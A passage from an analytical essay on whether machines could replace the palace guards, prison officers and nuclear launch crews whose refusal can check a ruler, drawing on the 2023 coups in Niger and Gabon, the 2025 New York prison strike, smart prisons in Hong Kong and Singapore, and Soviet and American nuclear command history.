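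Armed resistance to a coup can start a civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to one, but that an armed rival force makes it more likely. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes her comparison of a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with a 1965 attempt there that became a civil war. Some rulers may accept the risk. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, argues that leaders can improve their chances of survival through policies that make civil war more likely, leaving the capital stable while the countryside falls into chaos.

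The kind of force also seems to matter. De Bruin found that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the next year, but found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Even so, Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, fell to a coup in 1966 after setting up a Soviet-trained guard, which angered an army with British-trained officers, according to RANE's *The devious art of securing influence in Africa* (2016).

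De Bruin can't rule out that the rulers who create new forces are those who already expect a coup, in which case the forces may not cause the coup attempts. A reviewer of her book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wanted to see whether the results held under other measures of counterbalancing, and was unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents coups.

Machines guarding the palace could provide the resistance that makes counterbalancing work, and they would keep resisting even if the plotters seemed likely to win. But soldiers are reluctant to kill other soldiers, which makes a palace full of human guards harder to storm. An army unit facing robots would only have to destroy equipment.

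### Niger and Gabon, 2023

President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger lived inside his presidential guard's compound in the capital, Niamey. The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had helped stop a coup days before Bazoum took office in 2021. By July 2023 Bazoum had reduced the guard and begun to look into its budget, and Tchiani feared for his job, according to a Reuters reconstruction based on 15 interviews that appears in VOA's *Analysts*.

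Tchiani sounded out a few commanders in advance and waited until many troops had left for Independence Day celebrations in Diffa, a 20-hour drive away. On the morning of 26 July his men surrounded Bazoum's house. Bazoum reached a safe room with secure communications and stayed there for several hours, until it became clear that nobody was coming to help him.

Other forces could have intervened, and around noon the presidency announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack. Later that day, National Guard troops took up positions around the compound. But at about nine in the evening, officers from almost every branch of the security forces, including the National Guard's second-in-command, appeared on state television to declare Bazoum deposed. The next day the army command sided with the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between forces, and the National Guard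 ended its siege.

The safe room kept Bazoum out of his guards' hands for hours, as intended, but delay helps a ruler only if someone outside is willing to fight for him. The day after the coup began, the head of Liberia's armed forces urged governments in the region to limit the power of presidential guards, according to ADF's *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards* (2023).

About 2,500 of Gabon's 6,000 soldiers belonged to the Republican Guard (Gaulme, *Gabon*, 2023). French troops had restored an earlier president to power after a coup in 1964, and allAfrica describes him as surrounded afterwards by a French guard. France had created the Republican Guard, but by 2023 it had long been out of French control. The Guard had put down riots after Ali Bongo's disputed elections in 2009 and 2016, and many people saw it as the pillar of his regime.

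*Gabon, les dernières heures d'Ali Bongo au pouvoir* (Massala, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the days before the coup in Gabon, based partly on unnamed insiders. Two days before the coup, General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the Republican Guard, replaced many of the guards at the homes of senior officials, so many officials were no longer protected by guards they knew. An intelligence officer was surprised that Oligui had not consulted the president, but Oligui assured the palace that everything was under control.

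On the night of 29–30 August, state television announced that Bongo had won another election. About fifteen minutes later, officers interrupted the programme to annul the result. After a few warning shots, the plotters overpowered about ten loyal soldiers. Bongo's butler and doctor woke him, and he tried to call his wife, his son and Oligui himself before soldiers came in. He later called other security chiefs, but none answered. By mid-morning the plotters had disarmed the last of his loyal bodyguards.

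The 3,500 soldiers outside the Republican Guard did not stop the coup, though on paper they could have. The guard was better equipped and had already sealed off the capital, and DW's *Gabon* reports that a dozen army colonels were in the group on television. In both countries, the rest of the army let the guard hold the building.

### What machines could take over

Machines already do some of the work of sentries who patrol a leader's perimeter and raise the alarm. In November 2024 the Secret Service, which protects American presidents, confirmed that a robot dog was patrolling Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home in Florida. The robot, made by Boston Dynamics, carried cameras and sensors but no weapon. It could follow a programmed route or take commands from an operator, and human agents still guarded the estate.

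Access control is even easier to automate. Software can check faces and passes, lock doors and refuse entry to anyone who isn't on a list. In Gabon, such a system might have blocked the replacement guards Oligui sent to officials' homes, but only if someone else controlled the list. If Oligui had controlled it, he could have changed every guard in the capital by editing it.

Drone defence depends on machines because a small drone can cross a palace garden in seconds. Two drones carrying explosives blew up near the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade in 2018. Any leader has reason to want radar and jammers after that, so buying them is weak evidence that he fears his own guards.

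Bodyguards will probably stay human for longer. They have to push a ruler to the ground, carry him if he is wounded, and judge from a stranger's manner whether he is about to attack. Software can drive a car on ordinary roads, but a ruler's driver must also be ready to ram a roadblock or leave the road. A car that takes instructions over a network also gives plotters another way to capture its passenger. Software could take over much of the routine communications work, but the people who maintain the equipment and hold the codes could still cut a ruler off, as the plotters of 1991 did to Gorbachev. No access system would replace Bongo's butler and doctor, who reached him before the soldiers did.

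Replacing only the outer guards with machines could still matter a good deal. Suppose a palace has 60 guard posts, and staffing each one around the clock takes five people, allowing for leave and illness. The ruler needs 300 guards. If sensors and automatic gates cover 45 posts, he needs 75 guards and perhaps 25 operators and technicians. A ruler who couldn't find 300 people he trusted might find 100. But a plot that needs half the staff would then take 50 people instead of 150, so it would be easier to keep secret, and one technician might be able to open every gate.

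Armed machines that obeyed only Bazoum might have kept Tchiani's men out of his house. He would then have been under siege, dependent on food, water and electricity from a city he didn't control, and the army would still have had to choose a side. An automated palace guard could therefore protect a ruler from sudden arrest but not from an army that had deserted him. It would help him more if the army were divided, because it would give loyal units time to arrive.

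The public would also lose less from automating palace guards than from automating riot police. According to The Strategy Bridge, most successful coups against authoritarian rulers install another authoritarian. Palace guards who can still arrest their ruler are therefore a check on him, but removing him seldom brings democracy.

### Why the signs are weak

Automation at a palace would be hard for outsiders to detect. The sites are closed, and a few dozen robots and some new gates would make little difference to a national budget. Banks use the same cameras and locks, so buying them would not stand out. The public also would not see how the machines perform against a crowd, as it does when police use riot equipment on protesters.

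Nobody outside closed states such as North Korea and Turkmenistan knows how far they have automated the protection of their leaders. The Secret Service confirmed that it was using its robot, but a dictator's guard has no reason to be so open. Silence from these countries therefore isn't evidence that their palaces depend on human guards.

Even in more open countries, basic facts about guards are uncertain. Reuters put Niger's presidential guard at about 700 people, while Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) gave 2,000. PISM's *Coup in Gabon, but Lacking Real Change* calls Oligui a relative of Bongo, but Ofoulhast-Othamot writes in *Gabon coup* (2023) that he doesn't appear to be one. A reported cut in a guard of a few hundred could easily be a counting error.

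The size of the guard is still worth tracking over several years, using the same source each time. Bazoum shrank his guard and it overthrew him, so a ruler who makes deep cuts and stays in power may have found some other protection, though not necessarily an automated one. Turkey disbanded its presidential guard regiment after the failed coup of 2016, having detained nearly 300 of its members, and relied on police instead.

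Recruitment rules may be more informative, because they indicate whose loyalty the ruler thinks he needs. If a guard that had always recruited from one clan began hiring technicians from anywhere, the ruler might care less about who guarded him, or his clan might have too few engineers. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* reconstructed such patterns for Middle Eastern militaries between 1946 and 2013, but it relied on case studies and histories, which appear long after the event.

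The meaning of a purge depends on who orders it. In Gabon, Oligui replaced the guards as part of a plot against the ruler. A ruler who dismisses commanders himself may simply be afraid of them. But if he removes the head of his guard and several senior officers soon after a new security system comes into use, and nobody resists, he may no longer need their consent.

The most specific of these signs would be a single contractor running the doors, passes and cameras at the palace, the defence ministry and the state broadcaster. Whoever controlled that contractor could lock officers out of all three buildings at once, including the broadcaster, which the plotters in Niger and Gabon needed to announce that they had won. Governments also choose a single supplier to save money and simplify maintenance, so who owns the company matters more than the contract. A firm owned by the ruler's son would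 be more worrying than one that equips the country's airports.

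## Prisons and detention

A ruler who imprisons large numbers of people needs staff to guard them day and night. In early 2025, New York State had about 13,500 prison officers and sergeants for a little over 30,000 prisoners, or roughly 2.2 prisoners per officer. At that ratio, imprisoning 50,000 opponents would take about 23,000 officers. When authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale in 2017, they also advertised tens of thousands of security jobs, though many were in street police stations.

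A few people working in a detention system can do a ruler a lot of harm. In 1921 sympathetic British soldiers helped three Irish republicans escape from Kilmainham Gaol in Dublin. A Syrian military police photographer known as Caesar fled in 2013 with about 53,000 photographs, many showing people who had died in government detention. At Clinton Correctional Facility in New York in 2015, a tailoring instructor hid hacksaw blades in frozen meat for two murderers, who cut their way out. The officer who carried the meat to them said he didn't know about the blades.

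One helper is enough for an escape or a leak, but it takes thousands of officers to disrupt a whole prison system.

### The New York strike of 2025

On 17 February 2025 officers walked out of two New York prisons. The strike spread to 42 of the state's 45 prisons, and more than 12,000 officers joined it, according to the official account *New York Guard Soldiers, Airmen on Duty for Prison Guard Strike* (Durr, Schneider and Sutton, 2025). That was about nine in ten of the officers and sergeants. They objected to violence, compulsory overtime and a law that limits solitary confinement, and were not refusing to repress anyone. Prisoners' advocates linked the strike to the indictment of ten officers over the fatal beating of a prisoner, Robert Brooks.

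The next day Governor Kathy Hochul called out the National Guard, a force of part-time soldiers. At the peak, more than 5,300 of them were working inside the prisons. They counted prisoners, delivered meals and checked on people in solitary confinement every half hour. They and the officers who hadn't joined the strike made up about half the usual staff.

That was enough to keep the prisoners locked up, but not to look after them properly. *Four Months After Guard Strike, Prison Staffing Crisis Persists* (Gelardi, 2025) reports that officials kept people in their cells for days at a time and that at least seven prisoners died. Keeping doors shut takes few staff, so even a strike by nine-tenths of the officers didn't free anybody.

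The strike did stop the prisons from taking new people. Elmira Correctional Facility, the main reception centre, closed to new arrivals during the strike and for two months afterwards. By July about 1,000 people who should have gone to state prisons were waiting in New York City's jails, more than six times as many as a year before. The city had reopened a disused jail to make room. A strike like this would be a serious obstacle for a ruler planning mass arrests, even if no prisoner got out.

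New York declared the strike over after 22 days and fired more than 2,000 guards (Fortune, 2025). *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards* (Nieberg, 2026) puts the number fired at 3,000. A year after the strike began, the state had 10,956 officers and sergeants, down from 13,497, and 4,600 vacancies, according to *NY prisons still staffed by National Guard amid ongoing vacancies* (WXXI News, 2026). Nearly 2,600 National Guard soldiers were still in the prisons in August 2026.

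Of the more than 660 recruits New York sent to prisons in 2025, over 250 had resigned by the end of the year, according to WXXI News' *NY's prison system is in crisis* (2026). The same article gives a vacancy rate of 56 per cent, but 4,600 vacancies would be about 30 per cent. The higher figure may be a garbled version of one in a court filing from July 2025, which put staffing across 28 prisons at an average of 56 per cent of what they needed, after allowing for officers on long-term leave.

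Soldiers were an expensive and limited substitute for officers. According to the same court filing, they could not respond to violence, and they could not escort prisoners or cover a housing unit alone. WKBW's *Hochul's budget includes $535M to extend deployment of National Guard* reports that the governor's budget would take the cost of the deployment past $1.2 billion. One state senator calculated that the latest $535 million would pay for more than 4,000 officers.

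New York tried to replace its missing officers with new recruits rather than machines, offering bonuses and lowering the minimum hiring age from 21 to 18. The budget includes $400 million for fixed cameras in every prison, but Hochul had promised cameras after Brooks's death, before the strike, so they were meant at least partly to watch the officers.

### How a smart prison works

A smart prison uses cameras, sensors and software for routine tasks that officers would otherwise do. Hong Kong opened its first in May 2021 at Tai Tam Gap, a former minimum-security prison, according to the Hong Kong Correctional Services Department's *CE officiates at launching ceremony of "Smart Prison"* (2021). The government planned to use it for people resisting deportation who said they would be in danger elsewhere. Singapore launched a programme called Prisons Without Guards in 2017.

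Counting prisoners is the simplest task to automate. AsiaOne's *Hong Kong prisons test 'smart tech' to improve security, surveillance* reports that Hong Kong's officers counted heads by hand, which told them how many prisoners were in a workshop but not who they were. The prison chief wanted to combine facial-recognition cameras with wristbands that prisoners would scan before entering a room. This would also prevent an officer from hiding an escape for a few hours by miscounting.

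Officers also spend a lot of time escorting people. Singapore's prison commissioner, Soh Wai Wah, said in GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards* that facial recognition would allow prisoners to walk around unescorted, because software could compare where each one was with where he should be. Video appointments with doctors reduce trips to hospital. Hong Kong arranged 1,134 such appointments in 2025, up from 693 the year before, the news site HK01 reports.

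Officers at one Hong Kong reception centre had to patrol the cells every 15 minutes, and each round took nine minutes. In a trial reported by AsiaOne, a Dutch-made robot costing about US$76,500 did the round in six. If it takes five people to fill a post around the clock, a robot that did every round would save about three people's work. The prison chief wanted more frequent patrols because prisoners had hanged themselves between rounds. A robot might find such a prisoner sooner, but an officer would still have to enter the cell to save him. Six high-security prisons in Hong Kong now have drones that take off, patrol and land without staff.

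According to AsiaOne, South Korean prisons introduced robot guards in 2012, with sensors to detect abnormal behaviour. It is unclear whether any remained in service after the trial, so they are poor evidence that machines replaced anyone.

Singapore's AVATAR software uses fixed cameras to measure how often and how intensely prisoners move within a given area and period, and alerts a control centre when the pattern looks like a fight or self-harm, according to Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*. An officer then checks whether the alarm is real. By early 2026, Singapore had cameras in all areas used by prisoners but had piloted this kind of software in only two institutions, according to the Singapore Prison Service.

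Searches are harder to automate because officers have to handle bodies, bedding and belongings. Hong Kong planned to test a robotic arm that looks for drugs in prisoners' faeces, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tracking wristbands, video monitoring systems and drug-detecting robots*. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* (2026) reports that Singapore wants to introduce humanoid robots for its police and other public safety services by 2028, partly to search cells.

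Singapore has also started to automate the use of force. In September 2026 it showed journalists a 510-kilogram robot called PROTECT, which it planned to test in three prisons from October. The robot patrols a set route and can recognise people, but it can't yet detect an incident and act on it by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*. An officer in a control centre uses it to warn prisoners and, if they don't obey, to fire pepper spray up to five metres for about 20 seconds until other officers arrive. The prison service told Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, that officers would make every decision. The officer can therefore refuse to fire, as the pilot of a tear-gas drone can. The prison service had a good reason to want the robot, because assaults had risen from 54.4 to 76.7 per 10,000 prisoners in a year.

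### Monitoring detainees in China

At a police equipment fair in Beijing in 2024, suppliers exhibited cameras that they said could monitor a detainee's vital signs, facial expressions and risk of suicide. Dang's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* reports that the makers designed them for anti-corruption agencies, which can hold officials for up to six months without a lawyer. Suppliers also recommended them for "residential surveillance at a designated location", a form of detention outside prison that the police often use in national security cases. One company there listed prisons, the military and "secret government departments" among its clients.

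All of these claims come from companies with something to sell, and a list of clients doesn't show what each one bought. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that some Chinese provinces are testing cameras that continuously analyse prisoners' emotions and stress, but it doesn't name a province or a prison. The evidence confirms that such cameras are on sale and makes trials plausible, but it doesn't establish routine use. It is also unclear how well the cameras work. They can estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, at least in good light, but psychologists dispute whether emotion can be read reliably from a face.

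Having fewer guards could matter most in secret detention. A guard who sits with a detainee for weeks may be the only witness apart from the interrogators, and he could take a message to the family or later describe what he saw. If a camera replaced him, the agency holding the detainee would own the record. But preventing suicide is also a real reason to install a camera, because a death in custody can end an investigation and embarrass the agency.

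### Fewer officers or unfilled posts

None of these prison systems has published figures showing that machines replaced a large part of its staff.

| System | Earlier staffing | Later staffing | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 13,497 officers and sergeants, February 2025 | 10,956 in February 2026, plus about 3,000 soldiers | Fill vacancies |
| Hong Kong | 6,932 posts in 2018 | 7,243 in March 2024, and a planned 7,182 a year later | Keep staff and ease their work |
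| Singapore | About 2,500 staff in 2016 | No comparable later figure | At first no cuts, later fewer staff |

The number of posts in Hong Kong's Correctional Services Department rose by about 300 while it developed its first smart prison. The 2018 figure is from a department profile on accessinfo.hk, and the later ones from the Hong Kong Government's *Head 30 — Correctional Services Department*. The government told legislators in 2022 that the technology would help retain staff (*LCQ13*). AsiaOne reported that 6.77 per cent of junior officers had left in 2017–18, the highest rate in five years.

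The trend has since reversed. The Hong Kong Correctional Services Department will cut 179 posts in 2026–27 and plans to cope partly by using technology, according to its *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2026-27*. The average number of prisoners rose by 8 per cent in 2025, to 10,315, so the ratio went from about 1.3 prisoners per post to 1.4. Hong Kong's prisons have held people convicted over the 2019 protests and under the national security law, so the government could have a political reason to want fewer officers there. But the cut is part of a 2 per cent reduction across the civil service, which makes it weak evidence of such a motive.

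In Singapore, Soh called the idea of a prison without guards deliberately provocative and said he didn't plan to cut staff. But his successor, Desmond Chin, said in Justice Trends' *Planning and action to address unprecedented changes* that the prison service would "operate at a lower manning level" because the country's workforce was shrinking.

It is hard to tell whether this happened, because the Singapore Prison Service's *Inmate to Prison Staff Ratio* covers 2006 to 2018 and so ends a year after the programme began. A submission to Tasmania's parliament by the Onesimus Foundation gives a ratio for Singapore of 7.6 prisoners per member of staff. At that ratio, the ruler with 50,000 opponents would need about 6,600 staff instead of 23,000. The two ratios may count different kinds of staff, though, and software that had reached only two institutions can't explain a figure for the whole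 system. Singapore seems to have run its prisons with few officers for other reasons.

### Work that still needs people

Medical emergencies need someone present. One National Guard airman in New York twice saved prisoners from overdosing, although a prisoner told Gelardi that other soldiers just stood there during an overdose in his yard. Forcing a prisoner out of a cell he refuses to leave, known as cell extraction, usually takes a team of officers in protective gear, each holding a different part of his body. No machine shown in Hong Kong or Singapore can do this. Retaking a prison from rioters takes far more people. New York sent hundreds of state troopers to retake Attica prison in 1971, and the assault killed 39 people.

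These tasks are urgent but don't occupy every officer all day, so a state could leave a few people in each prison and send a mobile squad when something went wrong. The squad could still refuse, but a ruler could hand-pick it, and it would have less contact with prisoners than officers who see them every day.

Door failures are dangerous whether the doors open or stay locked. In June 2013 all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of a Miami jail opened at once, and one prisoner jumped from an upper floor to escape others who were attacking him. Doors that stay locked can be worse. About 360 people died in a fire at Comayagua prison in Honduras in 2012, many of them trapped in their cells, and survivors blamed guards for not letting them out. As that fire showed, having guards on the wing doesn't guarantee safety, but an officer with a key can respond to a fire that nobody in a distant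 control room has noticed.

A state that cuts prison staff because it trusts its machines also can't quickly reverse the decision. Eighteen months after its prison guards' strike, New York still relied on soldiers to cover for the officers it had lost.

### What to check

Staff-to-prisoner ratios are useful only if they count people who are at work. In July 2025 New York's Sing Sing prison had 592 security employees, but more than 100 of them were calling in sick each day. An observer should also compare ratios over time within one country, because definitions differ so much between countries. The most worrying change would be a large increase in prison places without a matching increase in recruitment. The first evidence of this might be in tenders for prison systems. A state that added 50,000 places but hired almost no staff would either be planning to keep prisoners locked up in crowded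 conditions or be expecting machines to do much of the work.

Night staffing can change a lot with little effect on the ratio of prisoners to officers. Suppose a prison has 1,000 prisoners in 20 units and 450 officers. Keeping one officer in each unit at night requires about 33 officers, allowing for days off and leave. If the prison replaces them with three officers in a control room, it needs only about five. The ratio rises from 2.2 prisoners per officer to about 2.4, a change that ordinary vacancies could easily cause. But the number of people who could open a cell at night falls from 20 to three.

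It also matters who can open the doors. Hong Kong has been installing electric locks, which are common in modern prisons and may still have a key for emergencies. Its prison service also proposed a central control centre at its new headquarters, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Enhancements on Information Systems of the Immigration Department and Correctional Services Department* (2022). Officers in each prison still control the doors if such a centre receives only pictures and alarms, but if it also operates the locks and officers on the wing have no key, a few people at headquarters decide whether anyone gets out.

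Much of what is known about New York's staffing comes from budget hearings and a lawsuit over solitary confinement. A closed country is unlikely to allow either, but its former prisoners can describe how many officers they saw at night, who carried keys and how long it took someone to come when a prisoner fell ill.

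## Custody and launch of nuclear weapons

A state needs thousands of guards to run its prisons, but the crew of one submarine can carry out an order to devastate a country. The people who launch nuclear weapons hold a veto role, but some can block much less than others by refusing, depending on how engineers have arranged the codes and keys.

### From order to launch in the United States

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. No general, admiral or defence secretary has that authority, as a senator reminded a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), and the law doesn't require the president to consult anyone. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes what happens next:

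1. The president contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and identifies himself with a code from a card. The code proves only that he is the president.
2. The centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.
3. Launch crews take sealed cards out of locked safes and compare them with the codes in the message.
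4. The crews unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave within two minutes of the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

Each underground crew has two officers, who must turn their keys together. This two-person rule prevents one officer from launching missiles alone and lets one officer stop his crew from launching. But five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the keys of any two crews are enough, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in the other three crews refused. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

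If each person independently had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the made-up figure used earlier for chains of people, refusals would stop a submarine from launching 59 per cent of the time and a squadron only 6 per cent. No machine has replaced anyone in the squadron. It needs only two votes out of five so that it can still launch after an enemy has destroyed some of its crews, and the rule works equally well when some crews refuse. An aircraft can also launch the land-based missiles if the underground centres are out of action.

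Crews have little basis for refusing a launch order. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, they check that the order came from the president, not that it is legal. Military law obliges them to disobey an illegal order, but they risk severe punishment, even death in wartime, if they disobey a legal one, and an officer in a bunker can't tell which kind he has received.

Knight-Boyle concludes that only senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that these officers would ask the president to explain himself. He couldn't imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order, though he granted that it was theoretically possible. An essay published by the US Air Force's Air University argues that a president is in effect asking the military to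 start a nuclear war, because he can't do it alone.

That seems right for a president who orders a launch on a quiet day without a reason. It is much less reassuring when missiles appear to be on their way and he has under ten minutes to decide. In a war, an erratic president could also more easily find a legal justification. Two officials have tried to add their own check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to consult him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley similarly asked officers to call him. In neither case did the officers have a legal duty to wait for approval from the official who had asked to be consulted.

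### What coded locks change

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says the lock should keep enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies from using the weapon. Concern about the allies was the original reason for the locks. President Kennedy halted the spread of American weapons among NATO countries in the early 1960s, and engineers rushed to develop the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were unenthusiastic because they thought no device could improve both safety and readiness.

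The locks move control of the weapons from their custodians to the centre, which holds the code and sends it with the launch order. A general who seized a base full of locked weapons couldn't use them, at least not quickly. But the locks only prevent custodians from firing without an order. Someone still has to enter the code and turn the key, and that person can refuse.

Nuclear weapons did not all get locks at the same time, and some American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from the centre until 1997. In a 2004 column that the blog io-port (2013) reposted, the former launch officer Bruce Blair recalled asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara was sure he had personally seen to them, but Blair thought he was wrong. Blair's story became famous for its claim that the launch code had been eight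 zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with other controls on use. A lock moves control to the centre only if the custodians don't know the code, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers designed a system that let the leadership bypass the whole chain of command and fire missiles directly from their silos or mobile launchers, Blair told the Los Angeles Times in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991). Unlike a lock, which stops a crew from launching without the centre's approval, remote launch takes away the crew's power to refuse, because the centre can fire without them. The Soviet Union had this capability four decades ago without any AI.

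### Who can launch in Russia

The Russian president's "nuclear briefcase", called Cheget, is a portable terminal for authorising a launch. In Soviet times the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command, had terminals too. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* distinguishes between the authorising codes that a briefcase sends and the enabling codes that permit missiles to fire, some of which officers have to enter at the launch site.

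Accounts differ on whether Soviet or Russian generals could launch nuclear weapons without the president. Tsypkin's *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004) translates testimony that prosecutors collected after the August 1991 coup. In it, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's link, said that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But the head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and a Western analyst told The Moscow Times that most systems could physically work without any authorisation. Time's *Where Is the Football* reported that Boris Yeltsin's set worked only together with the defence minister's. Boldyrev may have been describing the procedure, while the commission head and the analyst were describing what the equipment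 allowed.

Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but he depends heavily on the General Staff if the equipment still allows what the analyst described.

### Arkhipov, Petrov and Hering

Three men often serve as examples of human judgement in nuclear command, but the popular story about each goes beyond the evidence.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo and had to surface to charge its batteries. According to the National Security Archive (2022), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, mistook searchlights and warning fire for an attack, and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer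 and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Popular versions instead say that Arkhipov cast the vote that prevented a nuclear war.

Much of this account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. The crew members who described the incident did not see the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov left out his own part when he spoke about it publicly in 1997. Peace News compared three Soviet officers' accounts and found that they put the torpedo order earlier, while the submarine was still submerged. It still argues that Arkhipov probably helped to change Savitsky's mind, because the captain needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire.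 There is good evidence that somebody calmed the captain, but much weaker evidence that there was a vote.

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a missile-warning bunker near Moscow when Soviet satellites signalled an American missile launch (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The software automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. This took courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment rather than people.

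Petrov probably didn't prevent a war, though. Three more command centres would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. At worst, the General Staff would have sent a preliminary command to make the forces ready to retaliate. Petrov corrected a machine's error; he didn't refuse an order and had no power to stop one. Correcting such errors matters because a ruler who believes that missiles are coming may give an order nobody has time to question.

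Major Harold Hering had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam before he trained as a missile launch officer in 1973, while Nixon was depressed about the Watergate scandal. After a class, he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. He had assumed there was some check on one man's power to order a launch. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

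Hering's story rests largely on his own memories, shared with Radiolab (2017), and on the work of sympathetic journalists. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) is by a journalist who had dedicated a book to him before finding him. Hering never received a launch order, so nobody knows whether he would have refused one. The Air Force also had a serious argument, since an enemy might doubt that missiles would fly if crews wanted reasons before launching. But his removal made refusal less likely without any automation, and the number of launch officers would have been the same the day after he left.

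### The custodians in August 1991

The plotters who detained Gorbachev in Crimea on 18 August 1991 also cut the phone lines of the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, at 16:32. When the senior officer on duty asked about it, General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told him that this was how things should be and that it would last 24 hours. In Moscow, Boldyrev learned of the breakdown after five, asked someone to look into it and went home, according to The Moscow Times. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he had already heard about the coup on the radio.

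The commanders of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would last. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources suggesting that the three commanders agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow reportedly deactivated the other two briefcases. In a Chicago Tribune report reproduced on the blog Vukutu, Blair said American intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the land-based missiles, ordering mobile launchers back to their bases. Blair took this as defiance, because the move cut the missiles' links to the plotters.

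The plotters had put the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, in Gorbachev's place. Under Soviet succession rules, a backup briefcase should have gone to Gorbachev's legal successor if he died or lost office. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that they did. They could see that Yanaev was nervous and drunk, that his hands shook on television, and that parliament might reject his claim to office. A program that applied the succession rules might have given him the briefcase as soon as somebody entered Gorbachev's removal into the system.

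Historians have reasons to be cautious about these accounts. Nobody is known to have ordered a launch, so the commanders' plans to refuse were never tested. After the coup failed, generals had good reason to exaggerate their resistance. The chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and kept the politicians out, but Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times also called him a supporter at first, then printed a correction. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, concludes that the military did not mutiny. Sending launchers back to base may also have been an ordinary precaution.

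The custodians didn't protect Gorbachev, their commander-in-chief, either. They let the KGB cut him off, which Tsypkin attributes to decades of fear of the secret police. That September, Yevgeny Velikhov, a leading Soviet physicist, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that he still wanted to know exactly what had happened. The American senator Sam Nunn raised the subject with Gorbachev the same month and was not reassured, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2021) published.

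### What custody decides inside a country

Nuclear weapons are no use against crowds, but control of them helps determine who is recognized as the government. On 25 December 1991 Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase passed to Yeltsin, and foreign governments accepted Russia as the sole heir to the Soviet arsenal.

Custody matters even more when a state breaks up. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, raised the possibility that ethnic turmoil could lead to weapons being seized in outlying regions. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with Soviet missiles on their territory, but Moscow kept the means of launching them, and all three had given up the warheads by the end of 1996. If Moscow had not kept that control, whoever commanded the local bases might have had much more power.

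Foreign governments are reluctant to send troops against a nuclear-armed ruler, even one who is killing his own people. They might take the risk if they expected his launch crews to refuse orders, but remote launch would remove that possibility. Still, few governments would count on a refusal, so automation would only slightly strengthen a protection that every nuclear-armed ruler already has.

After 1991, Russia's leaders worried more about their communications being cut than about the missiles. Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and by 2004, according to Tsypkin, Vladimir Putin controlled his bodyguards, bunkers and communications through agencies outside the main security service. This made it harder for plotters to cut him off than it had been for the KGB to cut off Gorbachev. The reorganisation protected him from a coup more than new launch technology would have.

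### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

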